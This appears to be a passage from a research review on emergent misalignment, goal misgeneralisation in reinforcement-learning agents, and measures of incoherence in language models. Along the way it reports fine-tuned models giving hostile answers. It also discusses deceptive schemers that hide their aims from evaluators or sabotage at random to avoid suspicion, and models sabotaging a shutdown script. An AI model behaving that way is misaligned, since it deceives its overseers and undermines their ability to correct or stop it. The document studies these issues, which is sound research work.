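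*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, an Alignment Forum post, argues for a version of this account. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the insecure-code data and got answers that were odd more often than evil. The model answered that, as ruler of the world, it would make kindness and understanding mandatory. When a user described herself as a Muslim woman and asked about God, it replied "As a Muslim, I", as if it were continuing her text. It returned nothing for some questions. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had broken the controls added to GPT-4o and left something closer to the original text predictor.

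Text predictors learn from human writing, so the team predicted that the insecure-code model would sound more human. They collected 100 responses from it and from ordinary GPT-4o. The prompts were questions about God from users of various faiths and an instruction to act drunk. An unmodified GPT-4o then estimated the likelihood that a person had written each response. It rated the insecure-code model's responses far higher, and the difference was significant for every religion except Jedi, which the team had included as a control.

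This is weak evidence for a return to the pretrained state, because a model playing a malicious character would probably also sound more human than a polite assistant. The test included neither a pretrained model nor the secure-code control. A member of the original research team replied that the comparison with the controls mattered most, and suggested testing whether the insecure-code model resembled a pretrained model more than the controls did. The post also lists findings its theory doesn't explain. The secure-code control lost some coherence without becoming misaligned, and a GPT-4o model trained on number sequences with grim associations, such as 666, became misaligned.

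*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) included a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and compared it with its Instruct version and an insecure-code model made from the Instruct version. In one test, each model processed an answer in which an AI wishes it could kill people who are dangerous to it. The Instruct model assigned this answer a much lower probability than the other two did, and their probabilities were very similar. When the text stopped at "I wish I could", the Instruct model strongly favoured words such as "help", while the other two spread their predictions more widely and included "control" and "erase".

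Giordani's larger comparison doesn't support the view that harmful tendencies are coming back, although these examples seem to show it. The comparison covers nine datasets, some harmless and some harmful, with 400 answers from each. The table covers two of these datasets. A log probability nearer zero means the model assigns the answers a higher probability, and entropy measures how widely it spreads its predictions for the next token.

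| Answers being scored | Measure | Instruct model | Insecure-code model | Pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests | Log probability | −235 | −165 | −171 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Entropy | 1.14 | 1.25 | 1.48 |
| True answers to factual questions | Log probability | −77 | −34 | −43 |
| True answers to factual questions | Entropy | 1.14 | 1.40 | 2.19 |

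The Instruct model also assigned lower probabilities to true answers, and Giordani acknowledges that harmless and harmful datasets showed no significant difference. Post-training may have given the Instruct model a narrow style, so that it assigns low probability to most other text. Fine-tuning on short answers from another source could weaken that style whether or not the answers were harmful. The comparison doesn't include a secure-code model, which would have tested this.

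The figures are also inconsistent with a simple return to the pretrained state. On eight of the nine datasets, the insecure-code model assigned the answers an even higher probability than the pretrained model did, but its entropy had moved only 25% to 44% of the way from the Instruct model's value to the pretrained model's.

Giordani's most direct evidence comes from the models' activations. In each layer, he subtracted the pretrained model's average activations on insecure code from the Instruct model's and called the result the alignment direction. Along this direction, the insecure-code model matched the Instruct model in early layers, then moved towards the pretrained model from about layer 30. But the subtraction captures every difference between the two models, including format and tone, and the same pattern appeared when Giordani used harmless text. The pattern may show that the insecure-code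 model lost some effects of post-training, but it doesn't show that what it lost was its values.

Giordani also compared pairs of training examples with identical code. In one example the user asked for ordinary help, and in the other the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose. He calculated how each example would change part of the Instruct model's weights, and found that the changes from the two kinds of example often pointed in unrelated or opposing directions. He offers this as circumstantial evidence that training on insecure code given in response to ordinary requests reverses alignment.

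The opposition is weaker evidence than it looks because Giordani first subtracted the average of all the examples. When two groups are the same size, this makes their averages point in exactly opposite directions if they differ at all. If one group averages 10 on some measure and the other 8, subtracting the overall average of 9 leaves +1 and −1. The result shows that the user's request changes what the model learns from the same code, but not that one kind of request would undo alignment.

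The pretrained Qwen models provide the best evidence against the view that insecure code causes misalignment only by eroding alignment training. They had no alignment training to lose, yet training on insecure code made them far more misaligned than training on secure code did. If insecure code only exposed behavior that post-training had suppressed, the two sets of models should have answered alike. Betley and colleagues made this argument in their reply to the referees, along with the helpful-only GPT-4o result, and it is a convincing argument against the claim that emergent misalignment depends on safety training.

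Erosion could still contribute in models that do have an aligned prior. A partial loss of alignment is compatible with the entropy figures and with the modest correlation that Zhang and colleagues found between the harmlessness scores of drifted and pretrained models. The four groups in the Qwen experiment also do not include the pretrained model before any fine-tuning, so some of the gap between them may have come from secure code making the model behave better, rather than from insecure code making it worse. A defender of erosion could also argue that pretrained Qwen had learned some assistant behavior from its data and so had a little alignment to lose. That would explain a small rise in misalignment more easily than the large one Betley and colleagues observed.

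### Retraining as a test

If an aligned prior survives harmful fine-tuning, a little good training might restore aligned behaviour. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had fine-tuned on 6,000 insecure-code examples and trained it further, four examples at a time, on either secure code or correct health advice. After 35 steps, the misalignment score had fallen to 0.1% with secure code, because of a single ambiguous answer, and to 0.5% with health advice. OpenAI says recovery with secure code took 30 steps, or 120 examples, which is 2% of the number used in the harmful fine-tuning. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour did not fully return to their original levels.

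Retraining on health advice improved the model's answers on unrelated subjects, even though the examples never corrected its insecure coding. This suggests that the model may have retained the original Assistant, which retraining only had to bring back. However, the model retrained on health advice was more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training in another domain mainly suppresses the spread of misalignment, whereas training in the same domain comes closer to reversing what the model learned from the insecure code.

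But the same recovery could occur without a surviving aligned prior. A pretrained model can already simulate helpful characters, and a hundred or so good answers may be enough to select one. Or the harmful fine-tuning may have made a small change to the network that almost any good examples would cancel, whether or not the model had been aligned before. If either explanation is right, a never-aligned model should also recover quickly.

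Models that were never aligned can also score near zero on misalignment after retraining. According to Evans and his co-authors, pretrained models with no alignment training gave misaligned answers only 2.6% of the time after training on secure code, or 1.6% with the neutral labels. These models did not start out misaligned, so their scores don't show how quickly a misaligned model would recover.

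Retraining on code could even lower the score artificially. Wang and colleagues mention that models trained on code tend to answer other questions with code, which their judge doesn't count as misaligned. A model that answered a request for life advice with a harmless script would therefore appear to have recovered. This probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because retraining on health advice produced a similar recovery, but a test of recovery should check that the model's answers are useful as well as inoffensive.

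The important comparison is how fast a drifted model and a never-aligned one learn good behaviour from the same examples. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), researchers misaligned and then realigned instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Qwen and OLMo. They used pairs of datasets with the same questions but different answers, with 4,100 training examples in each. This procedure suits the comparison, but they applied it only to drifted models. Wang and colleagues also retrained a model that had started out aligned, and Betley and colleagues report no retraining of their pretrained models. None of these experiments provides matched evidence on relearning speed, so fast recovery can't yet count as a sign that a model was once aligned.

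The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could fine-tune a pretrained model and its post-trained version on the same harmful data until both gave misaligned answers equally often, then retrain both on the same good answers and test them every few steps. If the post-trained version recovered after 120 examples and the pretrained one needed 1,200, some of the earlier alignment would probably have survived the harmful fine-tuning. If they needed 120 and 150, fast recovery would be very weak evidence that a system had once been aligned. Training an untouched pretrained model on the same good answers would show how many examples it takes to learn the Assistant role from scratch.

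The tests would have to cover behavior that the good examples never teach, such as refusing dangerous requests after retraining on code, because a pretrained model has less to draw on there. The choice of model also matters, because pretrained Qwen2.5 models already answer questions as a chat assistant would and might relearn the role quickly for reasons unrelated to post-training. DeepSeek-V3-Base, which answered least often in the test by Liu and colleagues, would give a clearer contrast.

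## Experiments on agents trained from scratch by reinforcement learning

An agent that learned a video game from random play has had no contact with human text or values, unlike a pretrained language model, which has processed text about helpful assistants. None of the agent's behaviour can therefore be left over from alignment training. If never-aligned systems pursue one steady aim, while models that have drifted from their alignment misbehave without a consistent aim, the steady aim should be clearest in agents like this one.

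To demonstrate goal misgeneralisation, researchers train an agent where the intended goal and another goal earn the same reward. They then test it where the two goals require different behaviour and check whether it still has its skills. If it avoids obstacles as well as before but goes to the wrong place, it has kept its skills while pursuing an unintended goal. If it can no longer navigate competently, the test reveals little about its goal.

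### CoinRun and the yellow gem

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* applies this design to CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. The researchers trained the agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels with the coin always next to a wall at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random reachable places, the agent still handled the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

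Even an agent that ignores coins will bump into some of them by chance. The researchers therefore worked out how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. The real agent missed the visible coin less often than that, so it was not wholly indifferent to coins, though its main tendency was to reach the end of the level.

When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, or about 2,000 of the 100,000, the agent went for it far more reliably, and higher percentages helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and spread the coins over the last 20% of each level. Their agent learned to collect coins anywhere. So the failure depends on training data that hardly ever separates the two goals.

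"Reach the end" is ambiguous, because the agent could be moving right or heading for the end wall. To find out which, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. But the critic, the part of the training algorithm that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates when the agent was just in front of the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the actor, the part that chooses moves.

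In a second experiment, the same researchers trained a simulated mouse to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. They then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Training had not indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so choosing the gem was a mistake only if the designers wanted the mouse to seek lines. A third agent was trained to open chests with keys in mazes where keys were scarce. Given twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

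### A wrong goal or a lost skill

Shah and colleagues describe a failure that nobody had designed, in an agent from earlier research on learning by imitation. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes with each episode, and it receives a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a partner bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When Shah and colleagues substituted a partner that took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too. It steered skilfully around obstacles but kept incurring penalties, even though it could observe its past rewards, and it scored far worse than an agent moving at random.

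They also turned the agent's view upside down. It got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. The agent failed both tests, but it used its skills only in the one with the misleading partner, so only that failure counts as goal misgeneralisation.

Under their definition of goal misgeneralisation, a system has a goal if it behaves in a way that performs some task well, whether or not the network represents that goal internally. It is capable of a task if a little tuning, relative to training from scratch, would make it perform the task well. Goal misgeneralisation requires the system to be capable of the intended task in the new setting. Any agent that fits the definition should therefore be quick to retrain on that task, even though it never had the intended goal. This weakens the case for treating quick retraining as a sign that a system was once aligned.

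Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tried to correct an agent's goal partway through training. They placed cheese at random within a region in the top right corner of the mazes and varied the region's size. After two-thirds of the training, they replaced the ordinary reward with one based on GPT-4's preferences between pairs of runs. GPT-4 had compared runs from mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but the agent continued to train in the original mazes.

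For seven sizes of region, the corrected agent did better in fully random mazes than an agent that kept the ordinary reward. A region of size 1 produced no improvement, because the cheese and the corner remained indistinguishable throughout the agent's training. This matches the prediction that a learned goal can survive retraining that never exposes it. But the experiment can't show whether a never-aligned agent is easier or harder to correct than a drifted one, because it included no drifted agent for comparison.

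### Inside the maze network

The earlier maze research produced 15 networks, each trained with cheese in a corner region of a different size. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the network trained with cheese within the top right 5×5 squares. This network has 3.5 million parameters and takes a small colour image of the maze as input.

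They ran the agent in 10,000 mazes with the cheese placed anywhere, then kept the 5,239 where the cheese lay outside the training region and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a fork. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. In others it ignored the cheese and went to the corner, and occasionally it went to neither. The networks trained on the two smallest regions did not pursue cheese outside the top right area.

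Mini and colleagues then used three distances to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the fork to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. The prediction was right 82.4% of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, so the three distances removed about 38% of the errors. Longer distances made the mouse less likely to go for the cheese. The straight-line distance from the fork mattered even after allowing for the number of steps, although a mouse can't walk through walls, so an efficient one would care only about steps. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it.

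To find out how the network represents the cheese, they examined a layer about halfway through the network. The layer has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations that roughly maps onto the maze. They identified by eye 11 channels with high activations where the cheese was, then replaced the activations in these channels with values recorded in another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

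They could also redirect the mouse by changing just one of the layer's 32,768 activations. Setting this activation, in channel 55, to +5.5 often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze, past the real cheese. Squares far from the route to the top right corner were harder to target. In mazes of 13×13 squares, the mouse's average probability of taking each step towards the target was 0.647. At that rate, it would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only about 1% of the time, though it could recover from wrong moves. Editing all 11 channels raised the average to 0.695. Moving the actual cheese worked better, which suggests that other parts of the network track its location too.

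The channels may represent the cheese's location rather than a goal of reaching it. Mini and colleagues measured how the presence of cheese changed the layer's activations, then subtracted that difference. In most of the examples they show, the mouse then behaved as if the cheese were absent. Removing the network's information about the cheese would have this effect whether or not the network separately represented a goal of reaching it. The 11 channels also carry other information, since replacing their values with those from a maze with the cheese in the same place still altered the mouse's choices more than the same replacement in 11 randomly chosen channels.

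The paper's main conclusion is that the network pursues several goals depending on context and holds them redundantly, in many places. The internal experiments show that its attractions to the cheese and to the top-right corner are partly separable. Adding a "top-right" pattern of activations drew the mouse to the corner, subtracting the cheese pattern made it ignore the cheese, and doing both at once had both effects. The experiments don't settle whether the switching between goals could instead come from a single fixed rule, such as a score that weighs nearby cheese against the distant corner.

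On either reading, a never-aligned agent need not consistently pursue one goal. The same network, with no later training, chased cheese in some mazes and ignored it in others. An observer might wrongly conclude that the mouse had once learned the right goal and partly lost it. Behavior can therefore be inconsistent between situations without any drift. Error-incoherence, or variation between repeated attempts at the same task, is separate, and these maze statistics do not measure it.

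### Plans inside Sokoban agents

The older experiments inferred goals from behaviour, and *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* states that it does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation, the internal search that Hubinger and colleagues described. Two studies from 2025 come closer to demonstrating it, using agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agents learned from reward alone, without a built-in planner or an explicit model of how the game works.

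Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, call an agent a planner only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's activations, to predict which way the agent would next push a box off each square of the board. Together, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. Some routes changed before the agent moved, as if it had found a flaw in them. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting.

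To test whether the routes guided behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short way and a long way to the goal. The agent normally took the short way. They added the probes' patterns to its activations to mark the short way as unused and the first step of the long way as planned.

| Route changed | Success with the probes' patterns | Success with random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90% to 99% | 28% to 34% |
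| The path of a box | 56% to 81% | 4% to 32% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. The patterns clearly steer the agent, though the ones for boxes do so less reliably. They became readable during training at about the time the agent began to benefit from extra time to think, which supports the view that the agent uses them to plan.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found the plan in individual channels of a similar network, without using probes. For example, a high activation on a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The network extends routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and negative values at obstacles spread back along a route until the route disappears. If two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

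Zeroing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The larger number of channels explains only part of the gap, because zeroing a random 37 of the 59 still lowered the share solved by 41.3%. The researchers also used their account of the mechanism to improve the agent, which had trained only on 10×10 boards. Multiplying the weights that extend routes by 1.4 enabled it to solve a 40×40 level.

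Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimisers which act in an environment exist, and they offer this network as an example. It has an internal search and something like a learned estimate of value, which differs from the training reward. Training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every step, but the activations do not depend on a route's length. The agent favours short routes only because they tend to connect first.

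There is strong evidence that the Sokoban agent searches, but weaker evidence that it has a separate objective, because part of what it prefers lies in when it searches and not in the values it compares. The difference from the training reward is also harmless, since the agent still tries to put boxes on targets. The Sokoban studies therefore show an agent that plans but has no wrong goal. The maze agent did pursue a wrong goal, but that study did not test whether it planned. Together, these results make it more plausible that a never-aligned agent could plan towards a wrong goal, but none of the studies describes such an agent.

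Finding a plan inside an unknown system would also reveal little about its history, since models that were once aligned can learn to plan too. The Sokoban plans are unusually easy to read because the network's channels have the same layout as the board, and a language model has no such layout. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

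### Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes a formal test that doesn't require access to a network. It compares two explanations of a path through a grid. On the "agent" explanation, whatever made the path was heading for some square. On the "device" explanation, it followed a fixed rule that linked what was in front of it to a move. If both are equally likely at the outset, then:

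P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) ÷ [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)]

P(path | agent) averages over every square that might be the goal, and P(path | device) averages over possible rules. For paths that led competently to the wrong square, the probability that the path came from an agent was 0.9999, the same as for paths to the right square. For paths that wandered at random, which represented an agent that had lost the skill of navigating, it was about 0.07. The calculation can therefore distinguish a wrong goal from a lost skill, at least on paths that the researchers constructed by hand to represent each case. They admit that it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments and that it is hard to draw up a sensible list of possible goals.

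More recent measures are designed for language models. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's performance on a task with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose random play earns 20 points, full use of the model's abilities would earn 60, and the model earns 50. On a linear scale, its goal-directedness would be (50 − 20) ÷ (60 − 20), or 0.75. A weak model that fully uses its abilities can therefore score 1 without solving the task perfectly.

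This corrects for lack of skill, whereas the older demonstrations only checked that the agent still looked competent. But the evaluator has to name the goal first. The CoinRun agent would score low if the named goal were the coin and high if it were the end of the level, so a low score could mean that a system has no goal or that it has one the evaluator didn't test. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds controlled changes to the environment, tasks with several goals, and probes of the model's activations, which make it harder for a system to look goal-directed by luck.

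*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, whether from behaviour or from a network's internals. The CoinRun results give this some support, because the permeable wall ruled out one alternative description of the agent's goal but many others would still fit the same runs. Comparing training histories doesn't require full objectivity, though. It would be enough to apply the same measure, with the same candidate goals, to systems that drifted after alignment training and systems that were never aligned. However, it is hard to find candidate goals that suit both a simulated mouse in a maze and a chat assistant.

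### Small agents without language

These experiments can't be used to estimate how often never-aligned systems show any given sign. Shah and colleagues note that they deliberately designed many of their examples to misgeneralise, so the examples are little evidence of how often this happens in practice. The agents are also tiny compared with language models. The pretrained Qwen model that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned has roughly 9,000 times as many parameters as the maze network.

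These agents have no language, so two of the five signs, self-description and dependence on role, do not apply to them. Researchers can change an agent's surroundings, as Mini and colleagues did by moving the cheese, but this tests how the agent responds to opportunities, not to cues about who is speaking.

One of Shah and colleagues' examples avoids this problem. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknown letters and then works out a sum. When given a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, the model asked a needless question ("What's 6?") before answering. The example involved no reinforcement learning, and Gopher, unlike the mouse, could have answered a questionnaire or taken on a role. But its misplaced goal came from the dialogues in its prompt and would presumably have vanished without them,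 whereas the mouse's attraction to the corner is part of its weights.

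## Repeated sampling as a test of incoherence

The maze network behaved differently from one maze to another. A language model can also give different answers to the same question, because it usually picks each token partly at random. Repeated sampling means asking a question many times and comparing the answers.

Researchers in this field use "incoherence" in two senses. The first is a lack of text coherence, which is a judge's score for whether a single answer makes sense. The second, error-incoherence, is the share of a system's error over repeated attempts that comes from variation between them rather than from a consistent tendency. A model could write fluent, sensible answers every time and still recommend opposite things when asked the same question twice.

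### Answers that make no sense

The standard score for emergent misalignment can't measure text coherence, because researchers discard incoherent answers before counting the misaligned ones. Suppose two models each give 100 answers. All of the first model's answers make sense, and 20 are misaligned. The second model gives 60 fragments of irrelevant code and 40 sensible answers, 8 of which are misaligned. Both models score 20%, because the second model's score is based only on its 40 sensible answers.

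In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) report coherence separately. They fine-tuned four models on the insecure-code data and on the secure-code control, then asked each version the eight usual open-ended questions 30 times. GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment.

| Model | Coherence before fine-tuning | Coherence after secure code | Coherence after insecure code | Alignment after secure code | Alignment after insecure code |
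|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 98.4 | 95.8 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.2 | 95.5 | 80.1 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3 | 98.8 | 45.6 | 51.2 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.7 | 76.7 | 42.5 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

GPT-4o became much less aligned, but its answers still made sense. Qwen3 lost about half its coherence after training on insecure code, and slightly more after training on secure code. Its incoherence therefore looks like a side effect of fine-tuning on code, harmful or not. In GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5, insecure code did more damage than secure code, so harmful content may add to the effect. The differences between the GPT and Qwen models may also come from the training method, because Costa and Vicente adjusted all the weights of the GPT models but only a small set of added weights in the Qwen models.

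The score of a fifth model, DeepSeek-V3.1, fell from 96.0 to 28.1 after fine-tuning on secure code and to 7.4 after fine-tuning on insecure code. Costa and Vicente left it out of their main analysis because both versions answered most questions with code, and the judge could score only 18 of the insecure version's 240 answers. The pretrained Qwen2.5-Coder models that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned also tended to answer with code, so a model can develop this behavior with or without an aligned prior.

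The source of the training answers matters too. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers written by people, the model's misalignment correlated strongly with incoherence. Some of that misalignment may reflect a general breakdown in the model's answers rather than a change in its values. Text coherence varies so much with the model, training data and training method that a low score is weak evidence of whether a system was once aligned.

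### Dividing error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, give the second meaning of incoherence an exact form, using a standard decomposition from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

To apply this to misalignment, we can score each misaligned answer as 1 and each acceptable answer as 0. For a single question, the error is the average squared distance of the scores from 0, the intended result. The bias is the average score, and the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from that average. A model that misbehaves in 20% of its attempts has an error of 0.20 and a squared bias of 0.04, which leaves a variance of 0.16. For a set of questions, we divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors.

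| Model | Behaviour | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Misbehaves 20% of the time on every question | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| B | Always misbehaves on one question in five, never on the rest | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| C | Misbehaves 40% of the time on half the questions, never on the rest | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.6 |

All three models would have the same overall misalignment rate of 20%, so the rate Betley and colleagues report for the insecure-code version of GPT-4o is compatible with an error-incoherence anywhere from 0 to 0.8.

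A model's rate of misbehavior sets an upper limit on its error-incoherence. If a model misbehaves with probability p on a question, its variance is p(1 − p) and its error is p, so its error-incoherence is 1 − p. A model that misbehaves 2% of the time scores 0.98, and one that misbehaves 80% of the time scores 0.2. Over several questions with an average rate of p, the score is at most 1 − p.

Error-incoherence has a lower limit in models that misbehave more often, so comparing it across training histories can mislead. The pretrained models on the poster by Evans and his co-authors gave misaligned answers 58.2% of the time, so their error-incoherence could not exceed 0.42, whereas the limit for the insecure-code GPT-4o is about 0.80. These never-aligned models might seem more consistent only because they misbehaved more often. A fair comparison would need drifted and never-aligned models with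 similar rates of misbehaviour.

### Reasoning length and model size

Hägele and colleagues measured error-incoherence in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all of which write out their reasoning before answering. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixing real software, and answering questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. For the software tasks, they recorded which automated tests each attempt passed and applied the squared-error formula. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a logarithmic version, but other versions gave similar results.

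Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Difficulty alone might explain this, since harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts had higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for this result. A short chain of plausible reasoning may be able to justify only one or two of the possible answers, while a long chain could justify several. The pattern would then come from the questions rather than from anything particular to the models. The correlation still holds, but its cause is uncertain.

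Developers can also lower error-incoherence without changing a model's weights. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced it in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers had a larger effect, because it divides the variance by the number of answers and leaves the bias unchanged. If Model A's scores were averaged in groups of four, its variance would drop from 0.16 to 0.04 and its error-incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5. A product that combines several attempts could therefore appear more consistent than the model it runs on.

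The results for model size are mixed. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, with a lot of noise. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM accuses the paper of selective emphasis because coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most experiments. One of the researchers replied that this depends on how much weight each experiment gets, and that the finding about longer tasks is much more robust. Their revised summary describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent".

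In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the study's raw data and found that most conventional measures of consistency showed the opposite trend. Both results could be right, because error-incoherence measures the share of the error that comes from variance rather than the amount of variance. If a model's error rate on every question fell from 50% to 10%, the variance of its answers would fall from 0.25 to 0.09, but its error-incoherence would rise from 0.5 to 0.9.

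None of these measurements compares training histories. All the models had been post-trained, and none had been fine-tuned on harmful data for the study. Hägele and colleagues report accuracy but not error-incoherence for pretrained Qwen3 models.

### Networks trained from scratch to imitate an optimiser

The same study does include one kind of never-aligned system. Hägele and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network used in most language models, to imitate a simple optimisation program. The program searches for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables by repeatedly taking a fixed-length step downhill. The bowl is much steeper in some directions than in others, which makes the lowest point harder to reach.

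The researchers recorded 20,000 runs of the program, wrote each position and step as a string of digits, and trained networks of about 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict the next step. Each network then made its own runs of 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points. In this experiment, bias measures how far the average end point lies from the bottom of the bowl, and variance measures how widely the end points scatter around their average.

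Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell much faster, so variance made up most of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. These networks started from random weights and trained only on digits, so they never had human values. Their scattered errors are evidence against assuming that a never-aligned system will fail consistently.

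The evidence has two weaknesses. The networks always chose the most probable next digit, so a second run from the same starting point would have been identical to the first. The variance is therefore between different situations, as with the maze network, rather than between repeated attempts. RobertM also objects that a lack of ability differs from a lack of propensity. A small network that misses the bottom of the bowl isn't pursuing a different goal. The experiment shows that a never-aligned system with limited skill can produce scattered errors, but it doesn't test one that has learned a wrong goal. A commenter on RobertM's post gives the CoinRun agent as an example of such a system, and it failed consistently by running to the end of the level.

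### Steady goals and varying results

Hägele and colleagues interpret bias as consistent pursuit of the wrong goal and variance as the absence of any stable goal. They expect advanced AI to fail in ways that resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a hidden aim. Critics doubt that measuring bias and variance can support either interpretation.

An agent may vary its methods while keeping the same goal. Another commenter on RobertM's post notes that the best strategy in many games is to randomise, as when a poker player bluffs unpredictably. Whether such variation raises error-incoherence depends on what the researchers score. If designers want an agent to reach a blue door and it goes to the same red object each time by a different route, it fails on every attempt and its error-incoherence is 0. But suppose a model wants to sabotage a company and puts a flaw in one program out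 of ten, chosen at random to avoid suspicion. If the researchers score each program separately, its error-incoherence is 0.9, although its aim never changes.

One of the researchers replied to RobertM that a deceptive schemer (a system that hides its goal) would show up as bias because it would consistently achieve an outcome that nobody wanted. This holds only if the test measures that outcome. RobertM wrote in a separate exchange, with the commenter who cited the CoinRun agent, that deceptive schemers could look friendly while anyone was measuring them.

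There is a better argument for treating variation as some evidence against a wrong goal. The same commenter had reasoned that a capable system usually knows which action best serves its goal, so choosing at random would waste its abilities except in special cases such as games of bluff. On this view, high error-incoherence makes a competently pursued wrong goal less likely but doesn't rule it out. It still doesn't show whether the system was ever aligned, because a system can lack a steady goal whether or not it was once aligned.

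The opposite inference, from consistent errors to a goal, is weaker. RobertM pointed out that a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent, and the researcher agreed. Working systems can also repeat a mistake without any unwanted aim. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), coding agents attempted 50 tasks several times each. Llama 4 was reliably wrong on 33 and GPT-5 on 19. Failed repairs were far more alike on these tasks than on tasks where the outcome varied. On seven tasks, at least three of the four models were reliably wrong, which suggests that the wording led them to the same misreading.

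*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) also reports that agents were often consistently wrong. Of 61 cases where an agent behaved consistently on a hard task, automatic scoring marked 52 as wrong. About 30% of those 52 answers were correct but worded differently from the answer key, so the agents were probably wrong in about 36 of the 61 cases, or 59%. A shared misunderstanding explains these consistent errors at least as well as a goal does.

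The exchange with RobertM also led to a change of terms. One of the researchers acknowledged that the name "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence".

### Contradictions after narrow fine-tuning

Graham and colleagues tried to distinguish contradiction from harmless variation. They argue that even a perfectly coherent model may give conflicting answers if a question is ambiguous or the model has no preference between the options. For example, researchers found that some models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their task, which looked like self-preservation. Later work found that the resistance largely disappeared when the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority.

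Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 short, clear questions that either had high stakes or had an obviously desirable answer, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. They sampled each model 20 times per question, and Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. Consistently refusing to answer counted as one position. They summarised the split using entropy:

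H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

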